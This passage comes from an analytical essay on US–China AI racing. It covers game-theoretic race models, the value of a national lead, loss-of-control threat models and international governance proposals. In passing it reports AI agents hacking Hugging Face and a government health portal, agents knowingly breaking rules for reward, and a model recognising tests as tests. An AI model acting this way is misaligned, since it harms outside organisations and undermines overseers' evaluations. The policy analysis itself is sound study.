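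A state may also cause a disaster without winning the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the danger grows the more the loser's choices affect safety relative to the winner's. The loser's choices seem likely to matter with AI, since a lagging state could lose control of a system that is dangerous but not the most advanced.

A wide lead may make moderately hostile rivals more cautious but bitter ones more reckless. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in the same model, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) identifies a similar danger, though governments may not behave like the players in an idealised race.

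### When would both states hold back?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), simplifies the choice further. Two countries each decide whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by giving less attention to risk. The country that gets AGI first receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to $x$. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm $c$, representing catastrophes such as loss of control.

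A country gains from accelerating against a cautious rival if

$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c.$$

Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a cautious country has a 25% chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating then adds 2 to a country's expected payoff, before subtracting $c$ for the risk. If $c$ is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both end up with 5 instead of the 6 they would get if both held back.

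If $c$ is 3, neither country wants to accelerate as long as the other holds back. But each will accelerate if it expects the other to, because it will suffer the loss anyway. Mutual restraint is therefore stable only if each country expects the other to hold back, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that the countries need a way to verify each other's conduct.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability $p$. In the meantime, each country earns $C$ per round if both are cautious, while a country that accelerates alone earns $F$. If the countries choose their pace once and keep to it, mutual restraint holds when

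$$C-F > \frac{1-p}{p}\left[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\right].$$

With the first set of numbers, the bracket equals 1. If there is a 90% chance that AGI won't arrive in the next round, the payoff from caution needs to be only 0.11 higher per round than the payoff from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it needs to be 1 higher. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems closer, which is also when a mistake would matter most.

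Two countries can help sustain restraint by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. This can work as long as each country can detect the other's cheating, AGI is probably many rounds away, and joint caution leaves both better off in the meantime than joint acceleration.

The two countries in this model are evenly matched. In the contest that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, a small improvement changes a country's chance of winning nearly three times as much in an even race as in one where the leader's chance is already 90%. Countries would therefore usually be more tempted to accelerate when they are close. The difference would disappear if both thought the risk outweighed any gain.

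The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that one reckless country does as much harm as two. Abraham and colleagues list this among the model's limitations. If a second reckless project added more than 2 to the harm in the example, a country would do better to stay cautious even while its rival accelerated.

Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. They point out that an AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control. They add that a decisive advantage would require AI to improve fast, which is when control is likely to be hardest. A government with the strongest reason to race therefore also has a strong reason to fear winning. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial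 General Intelligence*, likewise finds that growing shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

These arguments work only on governments that take loss of control seriously. Suppose the United States thinks $c$ is 1 and China thinks it is 3. The United States accelerates, and China then does better by accelerating too, so the less worried government determines how fast both go.

### Three dangers of a race

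Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence carries a "triple risk". The United States could lose, the race could cause a war, or humans could lose control of AI altogether. They consider losing control the worst, because both rivals would lose.

They expect a race to cause loss of control in several ways besides tempting developers to skip precautions. It would leave less time to learn how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, and make it harder for American and Chinese safety researchers to cooperate. It would also encourage secrecy, so the public would know less about the risks. Even well-meaning developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. A 2020 survey they cite found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

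Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls typical of the nuclear arms race, and China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story that China is in such a race comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from policies meant to beat China. American policy hasn't consistently followed the story, since Washington has allowed some exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China.

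The lack of public signs is only moderate evidence, because a government trying to win a race might hide its efforts. Chinese companies are also competing hard to match the best American models, whatever Beijing thinks about superintelligence. But if Rendall and colleagues are right, American leaders who speed up AI development to beat China could start the race they fear.

They suggest that states share research on how to control AI, even with rivals. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing also weakens the race models' assumption that each team must slow down to make its own AI safer. A team that receives a safety method from others does not have to slow down as much to be careful, though some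 methods might also help it build more capable AI.

### What happened in 2026?

American politicians have used China as a reason not to slow down AI development. According to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), Trump claimed in September that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said that China had already rejected a slowdown and that "we don't have trust and we can't verify" that it would keep a promise.

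In the RAND model's terms, Sacks expects China to accelerate, so he wants the United States to do the same. Some people in China reason similarly. An account linked to Chinese state media wrote that serious talks could start only after the United States showed that safety rules also worked on its own companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development and said that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. But he also wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

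Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 after incidents involving their AI. By the companies' own accounts, the pauses they announced in August lasted between two weeks and several weeks. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, that close competitors give up all safety. The two companies are much more evenly matched than the United States and China, and each stopped some work without a treaty binding the other.

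The pauses show much less about what a company or government would do if caution threatened its lead. They lasted a few weeks, a small part of a seven-month lag, and the companies continued other work. The companies had also just seen evidence that their systems could do harm, which probably made the risk seem greater and gave them reasons to protect their reputations. The pauses came after the incidents, and it is unclear how much competition contributed to those incidents.

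Some of the incidents affected organisations outside the companies. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of that incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. An OpenAI agent also entered an Australian government health portal. Australia, an American ally, had no say in how OpenAI trained or tested the agent. A similar intrusion into a Chinese system would be a likely case for the new US-China incident channel.

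Accidents with other dangerous technologies have also crossed borders. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention genetic evidence that the virus behind the 1977–78 influenza epidemic probably came from a research laboratory. An intrusion into one portal is a far smaller failure than losing control of a superintelligence, but it shows that a country can suffer from another country's careless AI development without taking part in the race.

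### Could AI that people control still leave them powerless?

In all of these models, failure means a disaster caused by unsafe AI. Critch has argued that competition could also harm people when each AI system does roughly what its owner wants. In his 2021 essay "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like", companies automate their management to keep up with competitors. They increasingly trade with one another through machines, too quickly and in ways too complex for people to follow. Eventually the companies use up resources that humans need and machines don't, and no single company or AI is to blame.

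*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work, governments will have less reason to listen to their citizens, and citizens will be less able to put pressure on them by striking or refusing to fight. This can happen without any AI rebelling. Each state may see that it is handing over too much to AI and still continue, because a rival that hands over more will become stronger.

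Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about military power. Governments will want AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, and AI systems that give less weight to gaining power are likely to lose influence to those that give it more. They think this could lead to catastrophe even if the AI is aligned, meaning it pursues the goals its makers intended.

One reply is that people who really control their AI can use it to avoid this outcome. They could ask it to predict where competition is leading, to design an agreement and to help check that others keep it. Owners would also keep the wealth their AI produces, and governments could tax that wealth to support everyone else. On this view, if people end up powerless against their wishes, they didn't control their AI very well.

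The reply is persuasive about a single owner, but less so about a group of rivals. Two governments may each have a perfectly obedient AI that correctly tells them to keep automating as long as the other does. Obedience to a government also doesn't protect that government's citizens. Rivals also have much less time to negotiate if automation gives a state a large growth advantage. If handing decisions to AI makes a state grow 2% a year faster than a rival that keeps people in charge, it doubles in size relative to that rival in about 35 years. If the difference is 20%, it takes about four years.

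A balance of power among states doesn't remove this pressure and may prolong it, since rivals that stay evenly matched can't safely ignore each other's gains. But states could agree on particular decisions that none of them will hand over to AI, so that no state is put at a disadvantage by keeping people involved. The agreement Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions would be a small step of this kind, if each government could tell whether the other was complying.

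## Would it be safer for one state or alliance to lead decisively?

A state that is far ahead has less reason to cut corners on safety than one with a rival close behind. Some writers therefore favor the unilateral approach, which seeks safety through a decisive lead for one state or alliance. Its advocates in the English-language debate nearly always have the United States and its allies in mind.

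### The case for an American or allied lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) makes the best-known case for a decisive lead. He expects AI to take over AI research and then improve so fast that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He would still prefer a longer lead, because he argues that a country two months ahead would have no margin for safety, whereas a country a year or two ahead could use part of its lead to learn to control its AI. He wants to offer China a deal, partly to keep it from launching a last-ditch attack.

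In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies take the lead. The coalition would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and keep key chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the other benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped the adversaries would eventually prefer accepting the same offer to competing. The result could be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

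Amodei (2026) put much more weight on caution in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risks, if developers used the time well. But he wanted to slow down without giving up the American lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backed keeping chips from China and strengthening protection against the theft and distillation of American models.

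The American government wants the lead but does not want to slow down. Its 2025 AI plan is titled "Winning the Race", as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes, and Trump's opening statement calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In 2024, a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. But Katzke and Futerman observe that a government can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

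A state or alliance with a wide lead could hold back a dangerous model without letting a rival overtake it. It could offer other countries its technology in return for accepting safety rules, and it might be able to stop a country that was about to build an AI it couldn't control. In a balance of power, no state can overrule another, so the most reckless one may decide the outcome for everybody.

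### Modest, decisive and irreversible leads

These benefits require leads of very different sizes. A country only needs to be more than six months ahead to delay a model by six months. This lead is modest because its rivals can still defend themselves. The United States would need a decisive lead to stop a project inside China against the Chinese government's will, because China could otherwise respond with nuclear weapons. It would need an irreversible lead, which no later rival could undo, to ensure that no reckless project ever appeared again.

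A good argument for a modest lead therefore does not justify dominance. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

An irreversible lead would create what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the most important features of the world. A singleton could be a democratic world government as well as a conquering state. It could end arms races and ban dangerous technologies everywhere, which no state in a balance of power can do. But its mistakes could be permanent, because there would be nobody outside it to resist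 them or show that another system worked better.

A decisive lead could easily become irreversible. Others may catch up if the leader does nothing to stop them. Amadori and colleagues describe how the leader could use threats or war to force every other AI programme to stop, which would make its dominance permanent. A leader that wanted lasting protection from reckless projects would have a strong reason to do this.

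It is also hard to prove that a modest lead will stay modest. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) recommends a lead of 12 to 24 months for the United States and its allies, and rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. Yet in Anthropic's preferred scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, and each advantage helps produce the next. China could hardly distinguish that growing lead from the early stages of a bid for dominance. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described even Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

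Anthropic also expects a large lead to give the United States more influence over AI safety in China. In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, likewise wants to extend the lead to gain leverage in negotiations. Japan's acceptance of an inferior naval ratio in a 1922 treaty gives this some support. But Japan later left the treaty, so a lead may get a rival to sign an agreement without making it want to keep it. The American nuclear monopoly also didn't persuade the Soviet Union to give up building its own bomb.

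### How much time does a lead buy?

Suppose two countries have been advancing at the same speed and one is $L$ months ahead. The leader slows to a fraction $s$ of its former speed, while the follower carries on as before. The lead then runs out after $L/(1-s)$ months. In that time the leader makes only $sL/(1-s)$ months' worth of ordinary progress, so the extra time it has gained is

$$\frac{L}{1-s} - \frac{sL}{1-s} = L.$$

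However much the leader slows down, it gains exactly as much time as it was ahead. A seven-month lead gives it seven months before the two countries are level, which is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be enough, but only if the United States were willing to use all of it and end up in a close race with more dangerous AI.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. No available lead is that long, so he wants the United States to pause and seek an agreement with China. If negotiations failed, he would instead have it develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China. People who disagree about how hard AI is to control will therefore disagree about whether even a large lead is useful.

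The follower might slow down too. If it falls to a fraction $f$ of its former speed, and $f$ is greater than $s$, the leader gains

$$L \times \frac{1-s}{f-s}$$

months. With a seven-month lead, a leader at half speed and a follower at three-quarters speed, this is 14 months. If the follower slows as much as the leader, it never catches up.

This could happen because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares the Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. They can copy proven methods, buy training data after its price has fallen, and distil American models. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. That alone should put the American companies about 13 months ahead,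 but distillation closes about six and a half months of the gap. There is little evidence for the distillation figure, but if it is roughly right, slower American progress would also leave China with less to copy.

The same estimate suggests that the United States could give up some computing power and lose little of its lead. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount to the lead, each adds a little over three months. American companies could halve the computing power they use for research and still be ahead.

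Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar conclusion. He estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart can do research about 1.9 times as fast. He also puts the whole country's advantage at nine to one. If China spent half of its computing power on research and the United States spent the same amount, the United States would have

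$$\frac{9-0.5}{0.5} = 17$$

times as much left for running AI in its economy and armed forces. If four American companies each matched China's research separately, the figure would fall to 14, which is still enormous. Parrack adds that steady progress may cost little speed anyway, since safety failures have already cost OpenAI weeks to months.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticises Amodei for asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible only if export controls and security measures slow China by more than the United States slows itself. The article also describes a game-theoretic model of a race in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, showing China evidence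 of dangerous AI behaviour might protect the lead better than another export ban.

### Can the leader keep its lead?

Parrack says the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal models or research secrets overnight. He cites RAND research from 2024 and says AI companies aren't on track to secure themselves against foreign governments. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

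If China stole the United States' best model, the United States would lose its lead in models but not in chips. China would have perhaps a ninth as much computing power to run the model on. It could still use the model to speed up its own research and to do tasks that need only a few copies, such as planning a cyberattack.

Distillation is slower but harder to stop altogether. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk describes a large Chinese grey market that resells access to Anthropic's models. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but not the code it writes for a customer or the steps it takes on the customer's computer. Coding may therefore be the easiest skill for China to copy. It is also the skill in which a lead would be most valuable, because it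 matters most for automating AI research.

Anthropic sells the models that Chinese companies copy, so it has a commercial interest in stronger protection as well as a safety argument for it. It estimates that better enforcement could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower end is plausible and close to the 13 or 14 months ChinaTalk expects if China couldn't follow American work at all. A 24-month lead would probably also require the gap in chips to keep growing.

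### Would the leader slow down?

An American company's closest competitors are other American companies. If Anthropic stopped for seven months, the United States might still be ahead of China, but Anthropic would probably have fallen behind OpenAI. To use the national lead to slow down, companies would have to act together or the government would have to make them. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that Amodei wants an antitrust exemption so that companies can discuss slowing down. In September, the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

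Anthropic has since gone a little further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay on 30 November. Six weeks is about a fifth of the American lead over China. The delay is better evidence than a promise because it is expensive, but the evidence for it is the company's own account. Amodei also called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

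OpenAI's record is also mixed. It paused some training this summer, but 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that the company's safety framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection. OpenAI also released its model Astra after outside testers said they couldn't determine whether it was safe, partly because it recognised about half of the tests as tests.

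Amodei believes that a careful leader can raise standards across the industry, because other companies copy practices that attract staff and customers. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the higher standards don't justify the added speed if even the best company's precautions are inadequate.

Governments may be no more willing to slow down when they have a lead. David Sacks has said of the US lead over China that "every month counts", and someone who reasons this way might say the same about a lead of two years. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany wasn't close to having a bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else kept working on it.

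### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it self-defeating. They assume that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They say a state would benefit from winning only if it avoided a war, kept control of its AI and prevented the people running the project from seizing power at home.

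A rival that held both beliefs might attack before the project succeeded, unless it thought it could win the race itself. It would think that only if the race were close, and the leader would then lack the margin that was supposed to make it careful. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, because a lead wide enough to be safe by his standard would also frighten China.

The best reply is that governments hold such beliefs to different degrees. China may take superintelligence seriously enough to fund its own project but not enough to risk nuclear war over an American one. The United States might also want a head start in case China becomes more ambitious later, even if it doesn't believe China is racing now. These are reasons to think war is less likely early in the American project. They are weaker near the end, because the project's success would convince China that the danger was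 real.

Spying creates another dilemma. If China can steal American research, it can keep up and erase the lead, but if it can't, it has more reason to attack. This argument is convincing for a decisive lead, but a modest lead could last despite some theft. If Chinese spies obtained every American model six months late, the United States would stay six months ahead, and China would know that it wasn't about to become helpless.

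Loss of control is the second barrier, since a leap fast enough to give a decisive advantage would leave little time to learn how to control the AI. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a country could reach dominance slowly, partly because gradual advances spread across borders. Parrack's figures suggest it may be more feasible than they think. Ideas and models spread easily, but chips don't, so a country with nine times as much computing power might pull ahead gradually and have time for safety work. Its rivals would also have more time to decide whether to attack.

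A decisive lead could also be dangerous at home, because the few people in charge of an AI that could defeat any foreign army could use it against their own country. A government could divide control of the AI among several institutions, or allies could share it, but a hurried, secret project would leave little time to design such checks.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with numbers. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, their table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but then neither would ever want to race, which contradicts their text.) If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability $q$, holding back is worth $10q$ and racing is worth $2q + (1-q)$. It should hold back if

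$$q > \tfrac{1}{9}.$$

Even very imperfect verification could provide that much confidence. But the result depends on racing alone being worth only 2. If it is worth 9, a state needs to be more than 50% confident in its rival. If it is worth more than 10, no amount of trust is enough. Someone who expects the United States to keep control of a superintelligence and use it well could easily choose a value that high. The disagreement is therefore about how good winning would be, and the strongest part of *The Manhattan Trap* is its list of reasons why winning may be worth much less than it seems.

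Katzke and Futerman admit that a frightened government could race even if it saw the danger. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction should then build it. Now suppose that China also has a 10% chance of losing control, and that Chinese dominance is only $d$ times as bad as extinction. The expected harm from holding back is

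$$0.2\,(0.1 + 0.9d),$$

which is less than 0.1 if $d$ is below about 0.44. A government that considered Chinese dominance less than 44% as bad as extinction should hold back, even before it counted the risk of war.

### War, domination, loss of control and misuse

A balance of power mainly helps prevent domination and does little to prevent misuse by small groups. A decisive lead does roughly the reverse, helping more against misuse by small groups than against domination.

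| Harm | Modest lead | Decisive lead | Irreversible lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | Deterrence survives, but rivals may fear that the lead will grow | Most likely just before the leader succeeds | Unlikely afterwards, but the same danger on the way |
| Domination by one state | Rivals keep their independence | Depends on the leader's restraint | Depends on the restraint of every later leader |
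| Loss of control | Buys months for safety work, if the leader uses them | May require dangerously fast progress | The leader can stop other projects, but nobody can correct its own mistakes |
| Misuse by small groups | Delays the spread of dangerous models | The leader could stop other countries from releasing them | The leader could stop them permanently |

The argument about misuse deserves more attention than it usually gets. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, so anyone can remove the safeguards. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which one DeepSeek model, attacked with a common method of bypassing safeguards, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, but the US government ran the test. Anthropic also says that only three of the 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety test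 results as of last year.

A modest lead can only delay small groups from getting dangerous abilities. If Chinese companies publish models that are a year behind, a terrorist gets each new ability a year after the American companies do. Defenders can use that year. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding software flaws, and says the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Although a year is a long time for repairing software, it is a short time for preparing a country against a new biological weapon. A lead also gives no protection if somebody steals the leader's own model.

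## Would it be safer to put advanced AI under common control or to halt it?

A decisive lead and a balance of power both leave states competing over AI. Supporters of the transformative approach think this competition is the danger, because it gives governments a reason to take risks they would otherwise refuse. They want to change the system of rival states, either by putting advanced AI under common control or by agreeing to halt it.

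On this view, a balance manages the danger without removing it. Suppose a balance keeps the chance of a catastrophic war or loss of control down to 1% a year. The chance of at least one such catastrophe in a century is still

$$1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

Common control would also carry risks every year, so it would be safer overall only if its yearly risk were lower than that of a balance of power or if it were needed for a much shorter time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that every path except a halt carries an unacceptable risk, including one in which states restrain each other by threatening sabotage. That conclusion depends on MIRI's belief that superintelligence will be extremely hard to control.

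### The Baruch Plan

Governments considered common control of a new weapon, the atomic bomb, in 1946. That March, advisers to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, published the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They doubted that inspectors could police national atomic projects, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. The authority would spread these plants among several countries. If one state seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs, so there would still be a balance of power if common control failed.

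Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June, kept the authority but added punishments that no state could block with its Security Council veto. The authority would first survey uranium and thorium deposits, which meant sending inspectors into the Soviet Union early on, and then take control in stages. The United States would keep its monopoly until the whole system was working, and only then stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

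Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. They would keep their vetoes. The Soviet government expected America's friends to hold a majority in the authority, and it did not want foreigners inspecting its industry or deciding how much atomic energy it could have. If the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still have its bombs and the experience of building them.

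Stalin had already ordered his own bomb. According to an account in David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), he told his officials after Hiroshima that the balance had been destroyed. A UN commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Perhaps no order of steps would have satisfied Stalin, but with AI it would be just as hard to settle who gives up an advantage first.

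### Four current designs

"What an international project to develop AGI should look like" (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes a joint project modelled on Intelsat, which countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites together. In "A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion" (2026), also from Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests a short pause for negotiations.

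Two other designs start from a deal between the United States and China. In Plan A, the scenario the AI Futures Project announced in July in *AI 2040*, the two countries slow down together and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, contains a draft treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

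| Design | Who decides | What it limits | What happens to a state that breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project | A board whose members vote in proportion to their investment | Frontier training outside the project | It loses AI-related trade, and partners can switch off a member's data centres |
| Convention | Experts trigger the pause, and delegates then draft treaties | Frontier development for a month, then whatever the treaties cover | It loses its seat, and the treaties would have to set other penalties |
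| Plan A | The United States and China together, though each regulates its own companies | How capable AI may become | The other side destroys its data centres |
| MIRI's treaty | An executive council, at first only the United States and China | Large training runs, unmonitored chips and some AI research | Others impose sanctions, then disrupt its project |

### One project for several countries

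The joint project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. This would speed up AI at first, but Forethought accepts the speed-up in return for a lead large enough to allow pauses later.

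The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the support of at least five other founders to pass a major decision, and the others, with 48% of the votes between them, could not pass one without it.

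Several safeguards would stop the United States from taking over the project. Half the data centres would be abroad, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock it.

China could invest but would not be a founder. Even if it bought all the shares on sale, 23% of the total, it could not block a major decision. If it stayed out but stopped training frontier models, it would receive cheap access to AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Beijing would probably see what Moscow saw in 1946, an authority with an American majority that asks others to stop first. This design puts checks on an allied lead but doesn't give the two main rivals common control.

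### A month to negotiate

MacAskill proposes that the United States promise in advance to pause frontier development for a month when an intelligence explosion is about to begin. A panel of experts would use technical and economic measures to decide when to start the pause. Countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates to draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the protection of democracy once AI can replace soldiers and police. The United States would probably have the final say, much as it had with the UN Charter.

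The pause has to come before one country is far stronger than the rest, while others can still threaten to steal models, withhold equipment or even retaliate with nuclear weapons. But it has to come late enough for politicians to take the explosion seriously and for AI to help with the drafting.

A month-long convention would use up only a seventh of a seven-month American lead. That is very little time to write so many treaties, though MacAskill expects governments to do much of the work beforehand, as often happens with constitutions. A bigger problem is that the United States might soon afterwards be strong enough to ignore whatever it had signed. MacAskill replies that it might keep its word anyway, or that delegates could require all further development to go through an international collaboration. The second reply is stronger, but it makes the convention a first step towards a joint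 project. He calls his proposal a high-level sketch and doesn't plan to take it further.

### Slowing down together

In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side could audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, reports an estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The untraced chips might let a secret project reach an intelligence explosion after more than a decade, so the plan can't safely go on forever.

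Companies would publish their research, and both governments would raise a shared limit on capabilities at the same rate. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs were about as capable as the best human experts, and use those AIs to work out how to control more powerful ones.

Plan A would bring the two countries much closer to parity in AI. It would also have to restrain economic growth. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the United States would gain on China by a factor of

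$$\left(\frac{2.5}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 9$$

in ten years.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises a serious objection. The plan holds back software while computing power keeps growing, so an intelligence explosion would be much faster if the deal collapsed. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an explosion about five times as fast. If computing power has grown by a factor of $C$, an explosion is faster by a factor of

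$$5^{\log_{10} C}.$$

Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and ten-thousandfold by 2040. An intelligence explosion that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

The plan would make each side's computing power easy for the other to destroy. The United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other. If one side cheated, the other would destroy its data centres and expect to lose its own in return.

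Forethought doubts that the innocent side would go through with this. Suppose the United States cheated in 2040. By then, China would have 20% of the world's computing power and the United States 35%. If each side destroyed the other's data centres, only chips in storage would remain, and China would have 8% of those and the United States 80%. Punishing the United States would therefore reduce China from more than half of American computing power to a tenth. China would do it only if it feared the intelligence explosion itself more than American dominance.

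AI systems could carry out the punishment automatically, as Forethought suggests, but then nobody could stop them after a false alarm. It seems safer to freeze the number of chips first and let software improve slowly, the option Forethought leans towards. Governments could add chips later if this worked badly, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built. The main drawback is that better software could leak to secret projects.

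### Stopping altogether

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ operations and require approval for those above $10^{22}$. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI.

Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed do about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ low-precision operations a second. They would take two years to reach the higher limit but about a week to reach the lower one. The rule would therefore make large secret runs difficult, but inspectors would miss some small ones.

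Better algorithms would soon weaken these limits. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. If training efficiency triples every year, a permitted run could match it after

$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 3} \approx 1.3 \text{ years}.$$

A single breakthrough could do more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

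They would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable, while allowing work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This seems the weakest part of the treaty, because such research can need much less equipment than a large training run and is easier to hide.

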